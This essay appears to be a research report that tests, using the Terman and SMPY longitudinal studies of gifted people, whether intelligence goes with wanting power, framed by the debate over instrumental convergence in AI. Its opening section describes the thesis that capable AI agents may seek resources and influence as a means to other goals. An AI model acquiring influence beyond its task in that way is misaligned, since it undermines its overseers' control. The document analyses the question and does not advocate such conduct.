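# What the lives of exceptionally gifted people show about intelligence and ambition

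## What would it mean for intelligence and ambition to go together?

Psychologists have followed several groups of exceptionally gifted children into adulthood, and some into old age, recording their careers, incomes, goals and satisfaction with life. Lewis Terman began one of these projects in California in 1921. Another, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), has followed gifted Americans since 1971. The records are relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect more capable agents to seek resources and influence, whatever their final goals. Others answer that the cleverest people they know show no such urge.

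Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave that answer to TIME in January 2024. "The smartest among us do not want to dominate the others," he said, adding that the leaders in international politics are not the smartest among us. The interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that plenty of brilliant problem-solvers, himself included, have no wish to be anyone's boss. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar-sounding remark: "The physicists are not running the world." But Patel's remark is mainly about whether clever people have power, which doesn't show whether they want it, as LeCun was mainly discussing.

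### Ends and means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the two ideas behind the expectation that LeCun rejects in *The Superintelligent Will*. Both rest on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and influence. For example, a painter who wants to finish a great canvas and a missionary who wants to win converts both benefit from money, which buys the painter studio time and the missionary a passage overseas. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of drivers, who have many different destinations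 but nearly all stop for fuel. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent might care only about the decimals of pi.

Orthogonality gives no reason to think that clever people crave power, but convergence gives a reason to think they will pursue it because, as Bostrom argues, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. His argument is informal, though others have since tried to prove versions of it. Orthogonality is a thesis about which minds are possible, so evolution or upbringing could still have linked intelligence in human beings to a desire for power or a distaste for it. Only evidence about human beings can show whether they did.

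### Three claims about intelligence and power

The claim that intelligence and ambition go together may mean that more intelligent agents want power more for its own sake. LeCun denies this version, which we can call the appetite claim. If it is true, gifted people should name influence over others among the things they value most, and do so more often than their less gifted contemporaries. They should lean towards politics, the army and the management of large organisations, and they should tend to accept promotions that bring authority but leave less time for research. They should also be overrepresented in high positions, if only because more of them tried to reach them.

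The means claim, by contrast, is that more intelligent agents seek power more because they see better what it is good for. On this claim, gifted people need not mention power when they state their goals. They might talk about a cure for a disease, a theorem or a company, and then seek the budget, staff or position the goal requires. A biologist who wants the cure has a reason to run a laboratory and perhaps, later, an institute, while a number theorist who needs only paper and quiet has hardly any reason to run anything. So if the means claim is true, people's career choices should depend on how many resources their goals require, and the abler of two people with the same resource-intensive goal should gather more resources for it. High positions should fill up with gifted people whose projects need such positions.

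*Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong post that answers LeCun, takes this view of people in general. It says that most humans have no instinct for dominance and want money and power in order to beat a competitor, live in luxury or win admiration. Bostrom likewise attributes much human accumulation to social concerns such as status, mates and friends, and thinks that people who want extra resources for altruistic or other costly non-social aims are perhaps less common. He also grants that more resources are often not worth pursuing for an agent that cannot turn them into anything useful, or whose rivals have already taken what there was. What people give up for power is largely time, so a gifted chemist who declines to become a dean may have worked out that the post is not worth the time it would take. That is good instrumental reasoning and no evidence against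 the means claim. But if defenders of the claim explain every refusal this way, it cannot be tested. A test has to compare people with similar goals and different abilities.

A third reading, the success claim, is that gifted people who try for power get more of it than other people who try. It doesn't involve motives. If this claim is true and the gifted want power no more than others do, their stated goals should look like everybody else's, and their careers should differ only to the extent that high ability opens professions closed to most people. Among those who enter politics or business, the more able should rise further.

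The definition of "intelligence" matters a good deal here. Patel defined it in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people in the world. Under that definition, the success claim is true by stipulation, so no study could count against it. Bostrom uses a narrower definition, roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. But testing the claim requires a measure of intelligence taken without regard to what the person has achieved, and preferably before they have achieved anything.

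The fact that physicists do not run the world is also weak evidence against the success claim, because the claim concerns people who tried for power, and physicists chose physics. One reader of Patel's essay sensibly replied that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

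The three claims could all be true or all be false. Each predicts more gifted people in top positions than chance would put there, so counting gifted senators or chief executives cannot show which are true. What people say they want is mainly evidence about the appetite claim. Distinguishing the means claim from the success claim requires knowing what people were aiming for and whether they sought influence in order to get it.

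### Ambition, achievement, power and status

People use the word "ambition" loosely, so a study of one kind of striving can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller (2012), in *On the Value of Aiming High*, which draws on Terman's sample, treat ambition as a persistent and general striving for success. An ambitious person keeps striving after reaching a goal, and does so in more than one activity, usually for rank and wealth. Achievement motivation, by contrast, is the wish to do a task well. A watchmaker who takes a movement apart for the fifth time because it loses two seconds a day has plenty of achievement motivation, but may have no ambition to own a bigger shop.

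Psychologists often use David Winter's definition of the power motive, which covers having an impact on others, arousing strong emotions in them and maintaining one's reputation and prestige. This definition is broad, and researchers who used different questionnaires for the motive got different results. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, therefore divided it into three motives. Dominance is the desire to coerce others into doing one's will. Prestige is the desire for admiration and respect, chiefly for one's skills and knowledge. Leadership is the desire to take responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. All three are strongly related to a common desire for power, but they go with different behaviour. Of the three, only dominance predicted retaliation in an economic game in which one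 player divides money with another, and only leadership predicted who reached higher ranks at work.

For the dispute about AI, it helps to reserve "power motive" for the wish to influence or control other people, and to treat the wish for admiration as a wish for status. A pianist who lives for applause wants status, and it would be odd to count her as evidence that talented people seek control. In this sense, LeCun's remark about dominating others concerns the coercive form of the power motive. A gifted person could lack the power motive and still be very ambitious.

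Ability does not determine ambition either. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a review by SMPY's longtime directors, reports that participants in their mid-thirties differed widely in how many hours they would work even in an ideal job.

Finally, power-seeking is behavior aimed at gaining resources, influence or control beyond what the present task needs. It may or may not come from a power motive. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly anything else a person wants. Yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file. If gifted people sought influence for the same kind of reason, a questionnaire on the power motive could easily miss it, because personality questionnaires are designed to detect drives.

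### How psychologists measure giftedness

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test, say vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or puzzles with shapes. General mental ability is what these tests measure in common, and IQ is the usual score for it. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15 or 16, depending on the test. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 130 puts a person in the top 2.3%.

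Researchers do not agree on where giftedness starts. *Perfectionism and Anxiety*, a study of pupils near Paris, recruited gifted children from schools, two of which required an IQ of 130. *The Contribution of Executive Functions to Academic Achievement in Gifted Children*, a 2026 study, set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of a puzzle test and found 58 gifted children among 1,123 in southern Italy. SMPY has been far more selective. The top 1% of the population begins at an IQ of about 135 or 137, depending on the scale, and the top 1 in 10,000, called the profoundly gifted, begins at about 156 or 160.

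The word "gifted" covers large differences in ability. Lubinski and Benbow calculate that the top 1% contains over a third of the whole range of ability. The gap between IQs of 137 and 170 is as large as the gap between 104 and 137, but a school would probably put children with IQs of 137 and 170 in the same gifted class.

Ordinary tests miss such differences because they have too few hard questions. Kell and Wai (2019) point out in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that 1,700 students in the American high school class of 2017 had perfect scores on the SAT, the college admissions test, and that those students were surely not all equally able. Giving the test to much younger children solves this problem. SMPY gave the SAT, which is meant for people of 16 to 18, to children of 12 and 13, and at that age it is hard enough to separate even the very best. Most of these children had not yet met much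 of the material in school, so they had to work out answers that an older student might remember. Lubinski and Benbow note that SMPY also gave some of its 13-year-olds spatial ability tests designed for high school seniors, and that nearly all of these children would have reached the top score on such tests by 17 or 18.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes SMPY as a planned fifty-year study of more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. Four of the cohorts were identified in this way, and the fifth consists of science and engineering graduate students. Kell and Wai give the thresholds for the first three. A child qualified by reaching the threshold on either the mathematics or the verbal reasoning section of the SAT, each of which has a maximum of 800 points.

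| SMPY cohort | Year of testing | Ability level | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–1974 | Top 1% | 390 | 370 |
| 2 | 1976–1979 | Top 0.5% | 500 | 430 |
| 3 | 1980–1983 | Top 0.01% | 700 | 630 |

One high score was enough to qualify for the third cohort, so its members' abilities varied more than "1 in 10,000" suggests. Some of its best mathematicians had verbal scores near the cutoff for the top 1%, though Lubinski and Benbow estimate that essentially all its members had IQs of 160 or more.

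This procedure is especially useful for assessing the three claims because the test came decades before the careers, so nobody's success could have affected their score. But the test measured mathematical and verbal reasoning, not skill in persuading or organising people. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that a genius at physics may be an idiot about social matters, which the SAT would not detect. If gifted people turn out to be scarce in high office, one possible reason is that office requires talents that SMPY never tested.

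### Correlation and range restriction

Most of the evidence on ability and ambition comes as correlations. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together, where 0 means they have no straight-line relation and 1 means they rise in perfect step. If ability and some measure of ambition correlate at 0.30 in the whole population, people who are one standard deviation above average in ability are, on average, 0.30 of a standard deviation above average in ambition. If you pick two people at random, the abler one will also be the more ambitious about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. Researchers write r for the observed correlation and rho for the correlation after correcting for this error.

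Studies of gifted people also suffer from range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample scores within a narrow band. Height plainly helps in basketball, but Kell and Wai cite studies in which height among professional players had a trivial or even negative correlation with performance, because selection had already removed nearly everyone short.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the formula for the shrinkage when the sample was selected on the test itself. Let $r$ be the correlation in the whole population, $r_s$ the correlation in the selected sample, and $u$ the standard deviation of ability in the sample divided by the one in the population. Then

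$$r_s = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (u^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

If IQ has a standard deviation of 16 in a population and correlates at 0.30 with ambition, and its standard deviation in a gifted sample is 10.6, then the ratio $u$ is 10.6/16, or 0.66. The top of the fraction is 0.66 × 0.30, or 0.198, and the bottom is 0.974, so the correlation in the sample is about 0.20. Ten extra points of IQ go with just as much extra ambition in the sample as in the population. But the gifted people differ less from one another in IQ, while everything else that makes people ambitious varies as much as ever, so IQ accounts for a smaller part of their differences in ambition.

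The shrinkage can be much worse. If a sample contained everyone above the 1% line and their scores followed the bell curve, the standard deviation would be only about 5 points, and the correlation of 0.30 would fall to roughly 0.10. In a study of 300 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A researcher could therefore study 300 gifted people and report no link between intelligence and ambition, even if the correlation in the whole population were 0.30.

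Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the population figure from the sample if they know how widely ability varies in the population. The method also depends on how people got into the sample. Hunter and colleagues show that the standard correction is too small when a university admits students on grades and letters of recommendation, which only correlate with test scores. Comparing gifted people with the general population avoids most of these problems because the comparison includes the full range of ability.

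Range restriction also limits what people can learn from their acquaintances. When LeCun spoke to TIME, he presumably had in mind largely scientists and engineers, nearly all of them very able, who had chosen research over careers that involve commanding others. Even if intelligence and the wish for power did go together in the general population, he would have had trouble seeing it among the people he knew.

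## What separated the high achievers among Terman's gifted children?

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who brought IQ testing into American schools, started his study to refute a belief held by many doctors and teachers of his day that clever children were sickly and odd, and would burn out before they grew up. He expected to show that they were healthy, normal and well suited to lead the country. He planned to study them only as children, but he grew attached to them and kept following their lives. His successors continued to send out questionnaires after he died in 1956, and about 200 of the original 1,500 or so were still alive in 2000. Nearly all had scored in the top 1% as children, yet one was directing an atomic laboratory by 1945 and another had been tending bar a few years earlier. The group is therefore useful for studying what besides intelligence leads people to achieve.

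### How Terman chose the children

In the autumn of 1921 Terman's assistants began visiting schools, mostly in the larger and medium-sized cities of California. Each teacher of grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest from the year before. These children took a group intelligence test. Those who did well took a short version of Terman's own one-to-one IQ test, the Stanford-Binet, and then the full version. According to *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947), the cut-off was an IQ of 140, but 62 children with scores of 135 to 139 also got in, mostly because a sibling had qualified or because the test was too easy to measure older children properly.

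The search found 661 children in a school population of about 160,000. Terman added 365 from earlier testing and from volunteers in smaller towns, 444 who took only group tests (nearly all of them in grades seven to twelve), and later 58 siblings. That made 1,528 people, 857 of them male. The 1,070 who qualified on the Stanford-Binet had an average IQ of 151.

Relying on teachers' nominations is a weakness, since a teacher may mistake eagerness for intelligence and overlook a clever but inattentive child. Terman checked this by testing every pupil in three schools after the teachers had made their nominations. The method had found close to 90% of the children who could have qualified. He conceded that the children it missed may have been quieter in class or had poorer marks. So the sample probably contains too few clever children without much drive, but the shortage in the main group can't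 be large.

The children were also overwhelmingly white, urban and middle class. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) counts two African Americans, six Japanese Americans and one American Indian among them. Nearly a third of the fathers in the main group were professionals. Because Terman followed no group of ordinary children into adulthood, he had to compare his participants with census figures and surveys of college graduates. Some of the apparent effect of high IQ in those comparisons must come from family background, such as having a professional father.

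Terman also interfered in his participants' lives. In 1923 he wrote to the juvenile authorities in Los Angeles on behalf of Edward Dmytryk, a 14-year-old participant who had run away from a violent father. Dmytryk went to a good foster home and later directed *The Caine Mutiny*. Terman helped several others get into Stanford and other universities, and he sent many letters of recommendation that mentioned the study. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women said that taking part had changed their lives. Some gained confidence from it, while others complained of pressure to succeed or thought that the label of genius had made them complacent. Terman's help and the effects of taking part probably inflate the group's achievements relative to those of other Californians. They should matter less in comparisons between participants, unless Terman did most for those who were already the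 most driven. Nobody can now check whether he did, because he often helped behind the scenes.

### What the men and women became

By 1940 the men were about 30 on average. Of the 724 with jobs, 45% were in the professions, compared with 6% of employed men in California. Another 26% were in semi-professional work or the higher levels of business, compared with 8% in the state. Law was the most common profession, with 69 men, followed by university teaching (55), engineering (49) and medicine (44). In 1954 the men in white-collar jobs had a median income of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationwide.

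Few of them had much power over other people. Terman and Oden list 37 owners and executives in industry, wholesale trade and transport, 22 officials and executives in banking, finance and insurance, 10 men in advertising and public relations, and four owners or managers of larger retail businesses. These 73 men were about a tenth of those employed. Another 12 were army or navy officers. The list has no category for elected office, and none of the outstanding men they describe as of 1945 held one. The men who came closest to power were one of the army's youngest brigadier generals, the assistant director of a large foundation, a State Department official responsible for part of the Western Hemisphere, and the physicist in charge of the atomic laboratory, who was probably Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos.

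These figures could mean that the group had no special appetite for power, or that its members were still too young to have gained it. The average participant was about 35 in 1945, and Terman and Oden cite research showing that Americans were reaching leading positions 8 to 12 years later in life than they had 150 years before. They expected several times as many participants to hold positions of high responsibility by the 1960s, and they would not guess how many of the lawyers would go into public life. A comparison with the participants' fathers is slightly more informative. By 1945, 48% of the gifted men were in the professions, which reward expertise, compared with 33% of the fathers. The share in semi-professional and higher business work, which includes most of the bosses, was 32% in both generations.

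We can infer much less about motives from the women's occupations, because employers and custom closed so many careers to them. In 1940, 48% of the women worked full time and 42% were housewives. The 299 with full-time jobs included 92 office workers and 63 schoolteachers, but only five women in medicine and three in law. Two-thirds of the women with IQs of 170 or more were housewives or office workers, and childhood IQ was practically the same in every main occupational group. *Work, Relationships, and Balance*, a study of a later generation of gifted women, notes from Terman's figures that only 253 of his women worked full time at mid-life.

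### The most and least successful men

Terman and Oden limited their study of success to men because, they said, they had no yardstick for women's success. Together with a vocational counsellor, Barbara Mayer, they read the records of 730 men and picked out the 150 most successful and the 150 least successful, roughly the top and bottom fifths. They called these the A group and the C group. They defined success mainly as making use of one's intelligence, and gave a lot of weight to academic and professional recognition and little to income. This standard favoured professors over policemen who were content with their work, and the C group included men who had deliberately chosen undemanding jobs that left their evenings free. Terman and Oden thought that what separated an A from a C was often "little more than a difference in level of aspiration."

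Ninety percent of the A men had graduated from college, compared with 37% of the C men, and the A men earned $387 a month on average, compared with $144 for the C men. The A group included 27 university teachers, 24 lawyers and 16 physicians. Almost half the C men did clerical work, skilled trades, sales or similar work. Yet the two groups had done about equally well in primary school, and their performance began to differ only in high school.

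The A and C groups differed little in childhood IQ. Among the men who had taken the Stanford-Binet, the A group averaged 155 and the C group 150. On the Terman Group Test, which most of the older children took instead, the averages were 143.2 and 142.3. An adult test in 1940 showed a bigger gap, but schooling probably raised scores on that test, and the A men had far more schooling.

The two groups differed more in personality ratings than in IQ. In 1940 the men, their wives and their parents rated the men on a number of traits. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, calculated from Terman and Oden's averages. A positive number means that the A men were rated higher on the trait. The gap in Stanford-Binet IQ was 0.4 on the same scale.

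| Trait | Rated by the men | Rated by wives | Rated by parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration toward goals | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Perseverance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Self-confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Absence of inferiority feelings | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Freedom from egotism | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These ratings have a serious weakness because everybody involved knew how the careers were going. A mother whose son is a professor at 32 will probably remember him as persevering, and a man who could not find a decent job may have lost his self-confidence as a result. The ratings from 1922 are better evidence, because parents and teachers made them when the men were still boys. They covered four traits related to drive: prudence and forethought, self-confidence, will power and perseverance, and the desire to excel. The future A men already scored higher on the four combined, by about four times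 the standard error of the difference, which is far too much to put down to chance. On four traits related to intellect, such as originality and general intelligence, the gap was less than two standard errors. By 1928, when the participants were about 16, the ratings of intellect separated the groups about as well as the ratings of drive did, perhaps because the raters had seen the boys' high-school marks by then.

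Oden (1968) repeated the comparison after the 1960 follow-up, using the 100 most successful and 100 least successful men. The two groups again differed little in childhood IQ and more in confidence and persistence.

The A men's home lives contributed a good deal to their drive. Half of their fathers had graduated from college, compared with 16% of the C men's fathers, and twice as many were in the professions. More of the C men had parents who had separated or divorced. Among the siblings whose scores Terman and Oden could obtain, the average IQ was 135 in the A families and 120 in the C families. Terman and Oden took this as a hint that heredity played some part, though better-educated parents could also have raised the scores of all their children. The A men had also usually grown up in homes where people expected them to go to college.

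A few findings suggest that the successful men also wanted more influence over others. When the men rated their interest in twelve subjects, the most reliable difference was that the A men were more interested in politics, although they voted no more often than the C men. The A men had taken part in more extracurricular activities at school and college, and Terman and Oden say that they showed leadership far more often. In the Second World War, 82% of the A men in the army finished as commissioned officers, compared with 33% of the C men. Terman and Oden attribute this partly to education and partly to greater ability "or, perhaps, desire" to reach positions of leadership and prestige. Nothing in the records separates ability from desire. The A men may also have simply preferred to read about politics, and their wives and parents did not consider them more egotistical than the C men.

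Terman and Oden also compared the A men with 309 American Rhodes scholars of similar age. The Rhodes committees choose graduates for leadership as well as scholarship, so if a desire to lead matters separately from intellect, the scholars should have held more positions of authority. Five scholars were already college presidents and two directed large foundations, while no A man had reached either position. But five of the 150 A men were deans or heads of department, compared with three of the 309 scholars. The numbers are tiny, and the scholars also had the advantage of studying at Oxford, but the results are consistent with the idea that selecting people for both intelligence and leadership produces more heads of institutions than selecting for intelligence alone.

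### How much of ambition did ability explain?

Terman and Oden compared only the highest and lowest achievers, and they did not measure ambition itself. For a 2012 study, Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller used Terman's files on 717 of the participants, both men and women. They scored each person's ambition by combining several indicators from childhood to the beginning of working life. In their statistical model, personality, mental ability and the parents' occupations predict ambition, which in turn predicts education, occupational prestige and income. The model's final outcomes are life satisfaction and length of life.

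Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of ambition, with a coefficient of 0.31. This coefficient is like a correlation, except that it compares participants who are alike on the other predictors. The coefficient was 0.27 for extraversion, 0.26 for the prestige of the parents' occupations, and −0.16 for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad. General mental ability was the weakest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.09.

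Ambition in turn predicted education, with a coefficient of 0.48, and both income and occupational prestige, at 0.28 each. So in this group ambition mattered a good deal for careers, and it depended mostly on temperament and family. That agrees with the comparison of the A and C men, even though the two studies define success differently. It gives little support to the appetite claim, the idea that more intelligent people want power more for its own sake. Any support would also be indirect, because ambition is not the same as the power motive.

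### Were the ambitious more satisfied?

In Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's model, ambition had a positive effect on life satisfaction, but a much weaker one than on careers. The A and C men show a similar pattern. Ninety-eight percent of the A men who answered said they liked their work, compared with 75% of the C men. Terman and Oden judged 84% of the A men to be mentally well adjusted, compared with 63% of the C men, and fewer of the A men had divorced. But the two groups rated themselves almost equally happy by temperament. They also scored about the same on a test of marital happiness, although the A men's wives scored higher than the C men's wives.

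One reason may be that the men cared about other things more than their careers. Robert Sears, who had been one of Terman's gifted children and later directed the study, asked the men about their satisfactions when they were about 62 on average. He reported in *Sources of Life Satisfactions of the Terman Gifted Men* (1977) that they had placed more importance on satisfaction in family life than in work, despite their great occupational success. At 62, people's memories of what they wanted at 30 are not very reliable, and a retired man may well think more about his children than he did when he was seeking a promotion. Even so, the men's answers are hard to reconcile with a strong and lasting appetite for power in most of them.

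### What a weak link inside the group can show

Everyone in Terman's sample was bright, so comparisons within it can make intelligence seem less important to a man's occupation than it was. The professional men had an average childhood IQ of 153, only slightly above the average of 147 for those in farming, semi-skilled work and slightly skilled work. Yet the group as a whole entered the professions at eight times the rate of other Californian men. Family background explains some of that difference, but surely not all of it.

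The two childhood tests show the same range restriction on a smaller scale. The A and C men differed by five points on the Stanford-Binet and one point on the Terman Group Test. The Group Test had too few hard questions, so its scores bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 5, compared with about 11 on the Stanford-Binet.

The low coefficient for mental ability in Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's study, 0.09, is harder to dismiss because it already includes a correction for range restriction. But it is still uncertain. If we treat it as a simple correlation and use the spread of Stanford-Binet scores to undo the correction, the uncorrected figure is about 0.06, and the margin of error in a sample of 717 is about 0.07 either way. The correction enlarges the margin along with the estimate, so the figure for the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 0.2.

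The method of selection could also have hidden part of the link between ability and ambition. Teachers would probably notice a child with an IQ of 180 whether or not he tried, but they were more likely to notice a child with an IQ of 140 if she was also keen. The less brilliant children in the sample would then be keener than is typical at their level, which would weaken the link within the sample. Terman's check in the three schools suggests that this effect was modest in the main group, but he made no such check for the children who came in by other routes.

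The coefficient also describes people who are alike in conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and background. If ability makes children more confident and outgoing, for instance because school goes well, some of its effect on ambition would be counted under personality. The total effect could therefore be larger than 0.09, or smaller if abler children were less outgoing.

A weak link between intelligence and ambition can still matter when the difference in intelligence is large. The average Stanford-Binet participant scored about 3.2 standard deviations above the population mean. With a coefficient of 0.09, that participant would be about 0.3 of a standard deviation more ambitious than a person of average intelligence with the same personality and background. This difference would be negligible between two individuals, but if ambition follows a bell curve, shifting a whole group by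 that amount would nearly double the share who are as ambitious as the top 2% of the population. This assumes that ambition rises with ability at the same rate from an IQ of 100 to 151, which can't be tested with Terman's files because they contain almost nobody who scored below 135.

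## What positions and incomes did the most gifted children reach?

The fullest account of the careers of Terman's participants follows most of them only into their thirties, but SMPY's participants have described their careers at about age 50. SMPY also groups its participants by ability, so we can check whether the profoundly gifted (the top 1 in 10,000) gained more power than people who were merely in the top 1%.

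### Who took part

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded SMPY after Terman's study interested him in scientific talent. According to Nature (2016), Camilla Benbow met Stanley in 1976, when she was a graduate student there in a class he taught. She and David Lubinski have directed the study since he retired, and they moved it to Vanderbilt University in 1998.

Terman had relied on teachers to name the bright children, whereas Stanley relied on tests. In such a talent search, seventh and eighth graders who score in the top 3% on ordinary school tests get the chance to take the SAT (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*). This avoids the teachers' biases, but a 12-year-old who spends a morning on a test meant for 17-year-olds is probably keener than most, or has keener parents. SMPY also tried to help the children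 it found. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, by Lubinski and Benbow, lists better teaching for gifted children among the project's particular concerns, along with the origins of careers in mathematics and science. Some participants may have become scientists partly because of that attention.

In 1992 the researchers added a comparison group of 714 doctoral students, 368 men and 346 women, in their first or second year at one of the top 15 American programmes in their field. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) explain in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* that each programme enlisted every willing woman and then drew the same number of men at random. The students were 24 or 25 on average and almost all in engineering, mathematics or the physical sciences. They were roughly as able as SMPY's top 0.5% group. Unlike the profoundly gifted, who had been chosen only for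 their scores on a test at 12, they had already shown that they wanted a scientific career and could get into a top programme to train for one.

The researchers surveyed the two older groups in 2012 and 2013, and heard from 1,159 people in the top 1% and 491 in the top 0.5%. In 2017 and 2018 they asked the other two groups the same questions, and heard from 334 of the profoundly gifted (69% of those originally identified) and 525 of the doctoral students (74%). The profoundly gifted people who replied had scored higher in mathematics as children, and lower in verbal reasoning, than those who did not. The survey may therefore have missed a few people in careers that depend on words, such as law, a common route into politics.

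Everyone in the four groups grew up or studied in the United States. Three-quarters of the profoundly gifted were white, and most of the others were Asian. Men made up 79% of the profoundly gifted people who replied. Only 71 were women, so one woman's career can change the women's percentages by more than a point.

### Incomes and positions at 50

The table gives median incomes, in dollars of the year of each survey, and then the share of each group in five kinds of position that the researchers counted as high-impact. They had asked experts which jobs in other fields were comparable to a tenured post at a research-intensive university. "Law" means an attorney at a major firm, agency or organisation; "medicine" means the head of a major hospital division or a similar leader; and "government" means a post at grade GS-14 (the second-highest on the main federal pay scale) or above, or the equivalent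 elsewhere.

| Group | Number | Median income | Tenured professor | Law | Fortune 500 top executive | Medicine | Government | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, men | 707 | $140,000 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1%, women | 452 | $80,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Top 0.5%, men | 330 | $138,000 | 6.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 15.1% |
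| Top 0.5%, women | 161 | $78,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 12.4% |
| Top 0.01%, men | 263 | $170,000 | 10.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Top 0.01%, women | 71 | $101,000 | 12.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Doctoral students, men | 270 | $150,000 | 15.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.6% |
| Doctoral students, women | 255 | $105,000 | 11.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |

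The profoundly gifted men earned about three times the 2017 national median for men ($56,000), and the women earned about 2.3 times the national median for women. These are good professional incomes, but not great wealth. The differences between the ability groups are smaller than they look, because consumer prices rose by about 7% between the two surveys. In 2017–18 dollars, the men in the top 1% earned about $150,000 and those in the top 0.5% about $148,000. This adjustment shrinks the profoundly gifted group's lead over the top 1% from 21% to about 13% for men, and from 26% to about 18% for women. However, members of the top 1% group were three to five years older when they answered, and had had more time for promotions.

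Part of the income gap between the sexes comes from working time, since 69% of the profoundly gifted women worked full time, compared with 83% of the men. Among full-time workers, the median income was $148,000 for women and $176,000 for men.

Median incomes don't show that a few people became rich. Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 of the profoundly gifted with 586 of the doctoral students in their mid-thirties. Over 80% of each group had replied. Almost everyone who earned $250,000 or more was profoundly gifted, and most were men. High earners were often senior managers, such as corporate vice presidents. Only 20 of the 380 had taken an MBA, but 19 of them had done so at a top-ten business school.

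### Did the ablest gain more power?

Even within the top 1%, people with higher ability tended to achieve more. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication or an income in the top 5% of the country. In the survey at 50, the share of men in high-impact positions also rose with ability, from 12.9% in the top 1% to 15.1% in the top 0.5% and 19.8% in the top 0.01%. The share of women rose even faster.

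But tenured professors account for most of that rise. They make up 5.6 of the 6.9 percentage points by which the profoundly gifted men exceeded the men in the top 1%, and 11.4 of the 12.3 points for women. A tenured professor may be eminent and influential but direct only a few graduate students. The rise nearly disappears if we count only Fortune 500 executives and senior government officials, who are more likely to control large budgets and staffs.

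| Share of each group | Top 1% | Top 0.5% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | | | |
| Fortune 500 executive or senior official | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Tenured professor | 4.7% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| At least one patent | 6.8% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| At least one refereed publication | 23.6% | 33.3% | 43.4% |
| **Women** | | | |
| Fortune 500 executive or senior official | 2.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Tenured professor | 1.3% | 2.5% | 12.7% |
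| At least one patent | 3.1% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| At least one refereed publication | 17.5% | 29.8% | 50.7% |

This fits poorly with a strong version of the appetite claim. The profoundly gifted are at least 20 IQ points above the typical member of the top 1% group. If intelligence correlated at 0.30 with the desire for power, and commanding posts simply went to the people who wanted them most, the share of men in such posts should have risen from 3.6% to about 8%, or 21 men out of 263. The actual number was about ten. With a correlation of 0.09, which Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller found for ambition in Terman's sample, the share would have risen only to about 4.7%, too small a rise to detect in a sample of this size. The calculation is rough, because commanding posts do not simply go to the people who want them most.

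The figures for executives and officials also moved in opposite directions, and both rest on small numbers of people. The 3.0% of profoundly gifted men who were top executives at Fortune 500 companies were eight men, compared with four of the 707 men in the top 1% and four of the 330 in the top 0.5%. If ability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the profoundly gifted men and those in the top 1% would occur by chance about once in 200 tries, so there may well be a real effect. But the pattern was reversed among senior officials, who included two profoundly gifted men and 21 men in the top 1%. None of the 71 profoundly gifted women was a top executive, but even if their true rate were the same as the men's, a sample of 71 would contain none about one time in nine.

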